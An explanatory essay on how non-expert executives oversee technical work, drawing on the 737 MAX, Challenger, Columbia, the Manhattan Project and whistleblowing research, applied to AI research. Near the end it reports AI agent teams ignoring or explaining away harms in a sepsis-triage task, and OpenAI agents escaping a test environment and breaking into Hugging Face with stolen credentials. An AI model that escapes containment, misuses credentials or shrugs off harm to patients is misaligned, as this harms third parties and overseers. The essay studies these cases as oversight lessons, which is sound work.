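At least one of the missing checks required only simple arithmetic, but only someone who knew what MCAS did would have thought to do it. Under one rule, a plane must remain controllable after its stabilizer has been moving the wrong way for three seconds, the time a pilot is assumed to need to react. Boeing used the stabilizer's ordinary speed of 0.2 degrees a second, which gives 0.6 degrees. MCAS could move the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, which gives 0.81 degrees, about a third more.

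JATR concluded that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and could not assess it independently. The reviewers believed FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated unit. Some of the FAA's engineers had little experience with key parts of the design. A bigger office might still have missed MCAS, because the documents it received did not explain the system properly. But an engineer who talked regularly with MCAS's designers might have heard about the change even if nobody wrote it down.

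Boeing had the knowledge, but it did not always reach the people making decisions. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that the plane's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. The report blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" and the agency's closeness to Boeing. JATR was more cautious, arguing that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved. This seems right, and it makes safety depend on what the regulator's remaining staff know.

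### Delegation since the crashes

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each of the manufacturer's employees who act on the agency's behalf. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the safety review of a critical new feature. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the law allows larger fines for manufacturers that put undue pressure on these employees.

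The FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue the certificate that each new 737 MAX needs before delivery. In September 2025 it let Boeing start issuing them again, every other week. This certification checks how well Boeing built each plane and would not have revealed a design flaw.

In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had seriously misunderstood MCAS, even though it and Boeing had followed the established process. As of June 2026, two of the audit's 14 recommendations were still open. One was to update the rule on modified versions of existing planes, under which the FAA had certified the 737 MAX. The other was to improve the procedures of the group that evaluates how pilots will operate a plane. During certification, the description of MCAS disappeared from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that assessed training needs did not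 fully understand the system.

### What happens to people's skills when AI does the work

Like von Braun's engineers, many people who direct AI researchers today did the work themselves until recently. As AI takes it over, they will get less practice, and new recruits may never get any. Under ONR's guidance, the customer should know more as a project advances, but with AI researchers, each new model may leave the customer knowing relatively less.

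There is some evidence that experts' skills decline quickly. In The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

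The doctors may have come to rely on the tool to direct their attention. But the study was a comparison over time, not an experiment, and other things changed too. The centers did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors were much busier. Even with the tool, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had before without it. A helpful tool should have raised the rate, so heavier workloads or different patients probably explain part of the fall. The study also can't show whether the doctors' skills would return with practice.

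An experiment on programmers gives better evidence about learning. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in research for Anthropic, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Afterward everyone took a quiz without AI. The assistant group scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

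The quiz tested whether people understood the code and could see what was wrong with it, which is close to what an informed customer needs. But they took it right after a session of about an hour, and they had used a chat assistant, not an agent that does whole projects. Scores also seemed to depend on how the programmers used the assistant. Those who left the coding to it generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations or about concepts scored 65% or more. These subgroups had only two to seven people each, and the more curious programmers might have done better anyway.

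### Learning from the system one supervises

AI can also teach people things they would not otherwise have learned. In 2025 Greg Kestin and colleagues reported a trial with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student studied one topic with an AI tutor and another in a class that used modern teaching methods. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, usually in less time. But the instructors had given the tutor worked solutions, and nobody can do that for a research question whose answer is unknown.

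An AI tutor's design makes a big difference to how well students do without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested two versions with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on an exam taken without the chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave teacher-written hints and withheld the answers did 127% better in practice and about as well on the exam as students who had practiced without AI. Success with AI help was therefore a poor guide to what the students had learned. A manager who can follow an AI researcher's argument while the AI explains it may likewise have learned less than it seems.

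In some respects a model is a better source of conversational expertise than a human contractor. Collins had to fly to conferences to hear physicists talk, whereas a developer's staff can question a model at any hour and read much of what its copies write to one another. In 2016 Collins still thought fluent speech was "a distant dream" for computers, but current models are fluent. If the model that did the research also teaches people how to judge it, though, they may learn its mistakes too. The transport minister would have the same problem if everything she knew about signalling came from the contractor. Learning from another company's model would help somewhat, but not with misconceptions that the models share.

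A developer can find out whether its staff still know enough by repeating Collins's marking test. It could mix sound research with seriously flawed work, hide where each piece came from, and ask staff to mark them all without AI help. If they gave everything about the same mark, as the social scientists did, they could no longer serve as informed customers. Specialists would have to choose the test papers, so the developer would need to start while it still has people who can tell sound research from flawed work.

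The developer could also follow von Braun and have people do some of the research by hand. Half a day a week would take a tenth of each researcher's time, but only about 1.5% of the combined working hours of people and agents at OpenAI's reported rate of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher. The developer would lose more than this figure suggests, because agents also need the researcher's attention and a competitor might not give up the same time. The researcher would also have to choose work that teaches her something about what the agents do. Von Braun's engineers learned to judge Boeing's rocket stages by building the same stage themselves, but a person may be unable to reproduce even a small part of what a much more capable AI researcher has done.

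## How executives of technical organizations hear bad news

General Leslie Groves, who ran the US project to build an atomic bomb during World War II, was an Army engineer with no training in nuclear physics. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, he describes an early visit to the Chicago laboratory that was designing reactors to make plutonium. The physicists worked out on a blackboard how much material a bomb would need. Groves noticed that ten to the minus six had become ten to the minus five from one line to the next, and wondered whether they were testing him. The mistake was real and changed the answer by a factor of ten.

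Groves then asked how accurate the corrected answer was, and they told him it was good to within a factor of ten. If the estimate was 10 kilograms, the true amount could be anywhere from 1 to 100. He compared himself to a caterer who has to cook for somewhere between ten and a thousand wedding guests.

He had caught the slip because spotting it took only arithmetic. He could not tell whether the physics was right, so he asked people from another profession to look at it.

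### The engineers' spare tubes

In November 1942 Groves appointed a committee to review the competing ways of making bomb material. Its chairman, Warren K. Lewis, was a chemical engineer, and its other three active members worked for the chemical company DuPont. According to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*, the committee endorsed work on reactors before the physicists had one running. It doubted that an electromagnetic method of enriching uranium would ever produce enough, and recommended only a small plant. James Conant, a chemist who helped oversee the project, disagreed, and he and the committee compromised on a medium-sized plant. That was fortunate, because the electromagnetic plant later did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb.

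The committee was not very independent either. DuPont staff dominated it, according to the official history of Y-12, the Tennessee site of the electromagnetic plant. Groves was about to have DuPont build the reactors.

DuPont's own work on those reactors gave Groves a better check. The physicists' design had 1,500 tubes for uranium fuel, but DuPont built the reactors at Hanford, Washington, with 2,004. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that some scientists complained that DuPont was too cautious. In September 1944, the first reactor shut itself down within hours of starting up.

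A reactor runs only while enough neutrons are left over to keep splitting atoms, and one of the by-products, xenon-135, was absorbing too many. The DuPont chemist Dale Babcock says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)* that John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, had calculated that the by-products would not matter much unless one absorbed neutrons about three times as strongly as any atom then known. Xenon-135, Babcock says, absorbed them 70 times as strongly. The operators compensated by loading more fuel, and Bankoff (2004) recalls in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* that the reactor became steady with about 1,950 tubes in use.

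Bankoff, who worked on the start-up, credits a DuPont engineer who followed normal practice in chemical engineering and allowed a third more capacity than the calculations required. People who build chemical plants expect something to differ from the calculations, so they leave a margin without knowing what it will be needed for.

Others who were there tell it differently. George Graves, the DuPont engineer who usually gets the credit, says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *George Graves's Interview* that the story is partly myth. As he remembers it, the physicists asked for more tubes, and DuPont insisted on keeping a 10% reserve on top of that. Weinberg (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, a reply to Bankoff, explains that the physicists had planned for 1,500 tubes because uranium was scarce, and that a witness remembered the physicist Enrico Fermi as the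 first to suggest 2,004. In another interview held by the museum, Norman Hilberry, from the Chicago laboratory, says he thought Wheeler's constant worry about by-products had made DuPont so conservative.

The accounts agree that neither the physicists nor the engineers solved the problem alone. Wheeler worried about the right kind of problem but underestimated it, and the engineers' reserve capacity made up the difference. Graves had begun by asking Wheeler what fission products were, according to a profile by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Groves could benefit from this work without understanding xenon, but he had to hire engineers whose habits differed from the physicists' and let them spend money on a problem nobody could specify.

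His contract with DuPont helped keep the extra tubes. The government covered the company's costs and paid it a fee of one dollar, so DuPont gained nothing by leaving them out. Under a fixed-price contract, somebody would probably have cut them as waste.

Groves also told everyone on the project to bypass their superiors and telephone him if they saw anything likely to delay the bomb by even a day.

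### The night before Challenger

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster, and the engineers feared the cold would make the rings too stiff to hold back hot gas. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, and the forecast was far below that. NASA's managers attacked the evidence on a conference call, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break. During the break, one of them told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol withdrew its objection. A joint failed during the launch, and all seven people aboard died.

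The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident for the president, found that the officials who made the final decision to launch had not known about the engineers' objection. In a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", the commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety specialist to the call where the engineers raised it.

The engineers were right, but they had not made their case well. People on the call compared only the flights with damaged O-rings. One of those had launched at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The commission added the flights without damage. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates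 the evidence available the night before, because the right cutoff is easier to choose afterward. Still, a manager who knew nothing about rubber could have asked to see the flights without damage.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reports that estimates at NASA of the chance of a disaster on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of a loss by then was 22% at the engineers' figure and about 1 in 4,000 at management's.

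Feynman describes in his memoir how he asked three engineers and their manager to write down, separately, the chance that a flight would fail because of the shuttle's main engine. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, and when Feynman pressed him he gave 1 in 100,000. Any executive can ask the same kind of question. Even if she doesn't know which figure is right, she can tell from a gap of several hundredfold between people who work on the same engine that bad news is getting lost on the way up.

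### How warning signs became normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan thought that managers had mostly followed the rules, and that the problem was that the rules had let them get used to damage. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

The original design did not allow hot gas to reach the O-rings. When engineers found one eroded after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they investigated, found a likely cause, and calculated that the ring would have worked even with more erosion. NASA kept flying. The next time a ring came back damaged, engineers compared it with damage they had already accepted and found it similar. Each decision was fairly reasonable given the one before. After several years NASA was accepting damage that its own design had ruled out, which Vaughan called the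 normalization of deviance.

Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* describes Feynman's similar view that NASA officials had fooled themselves by treating repeated erosion as a sign that the seals were resilient. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is little reassurance about the next.

Vaughan's account fits the managers better than Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers on the call. He had not come to see the damage as normal. Six months earlier, he had warned in a memo that the joint could cause a fatal catastrophe, but he could not prove that the next flight would fail.

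NASA made much the same mistake with Columbia. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had broken off on most earlier flights, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The engineers assessing the damage wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. According to the board that investigated the accident, the engineers made three requests, and managers approved none. One request had already reached the Defense Department when the head of the mission management team canceled it because she could not find anyone who had formally required the pictures. On February 1 hot gas entered the wing during the return to Earth, and seven more astronauts died.

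Engineers normally have to show that a spacecraft is safe. The investigators noticed that these engineers instead had to show that it was unsafe before they could get the pictures that might have proved it. An executive can correct this without any technical knowledge by deciding in advance who has to prove what.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and decide whether to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. A shuttle manager who wanted to fly with damaged seals would then have to persuade engineers who gained nothing from an on-time launch.

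An authority like this makes sure that the executive hears the objection, but he can still overrule it. Before a shuttle flight in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety formally recorded their objections to launching because foam might damage the shuttle. The administrator, Michael Griffin, launched anyway, reasoning that the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait at the space station for rescue. The two objectors did not appeal, for the same reason. The flight went well, though that is weak evidence about the risk. Unlike the officials who launched Challenger, Griffin knew about the objections when he decided to launch.

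### Police patrols and fire alarms

Groves's telephone rule and the engineers' requests for images both relied on someone lower in the organization to speak up. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, compares this kind of oversight to a fire alarm and contrasts it with a police patrol. In a police patrol, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work for violations. In the fire-alarm kind, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the right to see what an agency is doing and to complain, then investigates when someone does.

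McCubbins and Schwartz defended Congress against the long-standing charge that it neglected oversight because it rarely patrolled, meaning that it rarely inspected agencies' work for violations. They argued that it sensibly preferred alarms, meaning complaints that other people bring to it. Patrols use up a legislator's time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong, and a small sample misses most violations. Alarms take little of her time, because the people who complain do the searching, and she can take credit for helping them.

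Relying on others to raise an alarm also suits a principal who cannot judge the work, because someone who understands it tells her where to look. But this works only if somebody notices the fault, knows that it matters, is willing to object, and can reach a person who can act. A farmer who loses a subsidy notices at once, but only NASA's own staff and contractors could have noticed an eroded O-ring and raised the alarm.

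*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). The media and industry regulators exposed about 13% each. Auditors and the commission, whose job was to look for fraud, thus exposed fewer cases than people who came across fraud during other work.

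In 82% of the cases where the employee who exposed the fraud was named, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities. Money seems to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where the government is often the victim, an employee can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The study also covers only frauds that came to light, so it cannot show how many employees saw something and kept quiet.

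### Bosses who could do the job

An executive who knows the work may need fewer warnings and may recognize a serious one sooner. Amanda Goodall has collected evidence that such leaders do better. In a 2011 study of top-ranked American hospitals in three specialties, she found that those run by doctors scored about 25% higher on quality than those run by professional managers. She had earlier found that research universities tended to improve more when their presidents were more highly cited scholars.

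Benjamin Artz, Goodall and Andrew Oswald studied ordinary supervisors in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being* (2017). In data on about 35,000 American and British workers, a boss's technical competence, measured partly by whether the boss could do the worker's job if necessary, predicted job satisfaction better than anything else in the study, including pay. In the part of the data that tracked workers over time, those who stayed in the same job became happier when their boss became more competent.

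These studies don't establish that expertise causes good results. The best hospitals may find it easier to attract doctors who can also manage. In the survey, workers rated their own bosses, and someone who enjoys a job may think better of the boss. Job satisfaction also doesn't show that errors get caught, and none of the studies measured whether bad news reached top executives.

Challenger does not fit the theory well. The Thiokol executive who switched from an engineer's role to a manager's and dropped his objection to the launch was an engineer, and so were the NASA managers who pressed him. They knew enough to find weaknesses in the case against launching, which made them harder to persuade than a layperson might have been.

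### When everyone on the team is an AI agent

AI agents could in principle be excellent at raising alarms, since they have no salary to lose. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that handle a safety problem well alone still do so in a team. They asked five Anthropic models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight others, all copies of the same model.

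The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so treating even 27 patients and no one else would bring the average to

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

No agent could meet both goals, so each had to choose which to sacrifice. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, teams missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than a single agent did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone or how a team behaved on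 another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they noticed fewer failures. When they did notice one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or decided it was someone else's responsibility. On the sepsis task, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4 when the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

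This is suggestive but not proof, because the researchers did not assign those behaviors at random. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support its findings with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviors explained much less. Developers also usually want an agent to stick to its own part, since one that rewrites other people's work uninvited can be dangerous too.

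The attempted remedies are the most useful part for an executive. Telling all the agents that they were personally responsible for safety, making them report concerns to the manager, or having them review one another's work did not reliably close the gap on the sepsis task. Naming one agent as safety lead, responsible for the whole system's safety and able to change any file, helped much more, though it worked well for three of the models and unevenly for the other two. Adding a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements at the start gave the most reliable results, even in the worst tenth of runs.

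The safety lead resembles the technical authority that the Columbia investigators wanted, and the agents reporting to a manager resemble the engineers who asked for photographs. In another test, where agents wrote consulting proposals, Srinivasan and colleagues placed an ethics lead outside the chain of command. They report this in detail for only one model, and its teams with an ethics lead scored better on ethics than a single agent. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently. A safety lead that is a copy of its teammates will share their misconceptions, and it may pick up cheating from them, as agents did in Vaid's experiments.

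A developer can test its warning system in a way NASA could not. It can plant a serious fault in each of a hundred projects and count how often an agent notices the fault, how often one objects, and how often the objection reaches a person. If agents notice the fault in 90 projects but a person hears about it in only five, the developer needs a better way for agents to report faults more than it needs a more capable model.

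An organization that relies on AI agents to report faults also has to limit false alarms. Suppose agents finish 1,000 tasks a day and two contain a serious fault. If the agents report 90% of serious faults but also raise a false alarm on 2% of sound work, an executive will get about 22 alarms a day, and only about one in twelve will be real. She may soon treat alarms as routine, as NASA did with foam strikes on the space shuttle. She could have other agents sort the alarms first, but then she would hear the bad news only if those agents passed it on.

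### The people still inside

For now, people at the AI companies also notice faults and object to them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, the outside evaluator, to investigate. On October 9 it said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

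*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with them. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly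 about safety.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the firings as a dispute about how staff may work with outside evaluators. Outsiders can't settle it without seeing the policies and what the researchers sent. A company has good reasons to control its secrets, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work. But an outside evaluator needs sensitive information to find serious problems. If managers can decide afterward which conversations were allowed, careful employees will tell the evaluator less than it needs to know. A company that wants outside evaluation to work could agree with the evaluator beforehand on what staff may share, and let someone outside management rule on alleged breaches.
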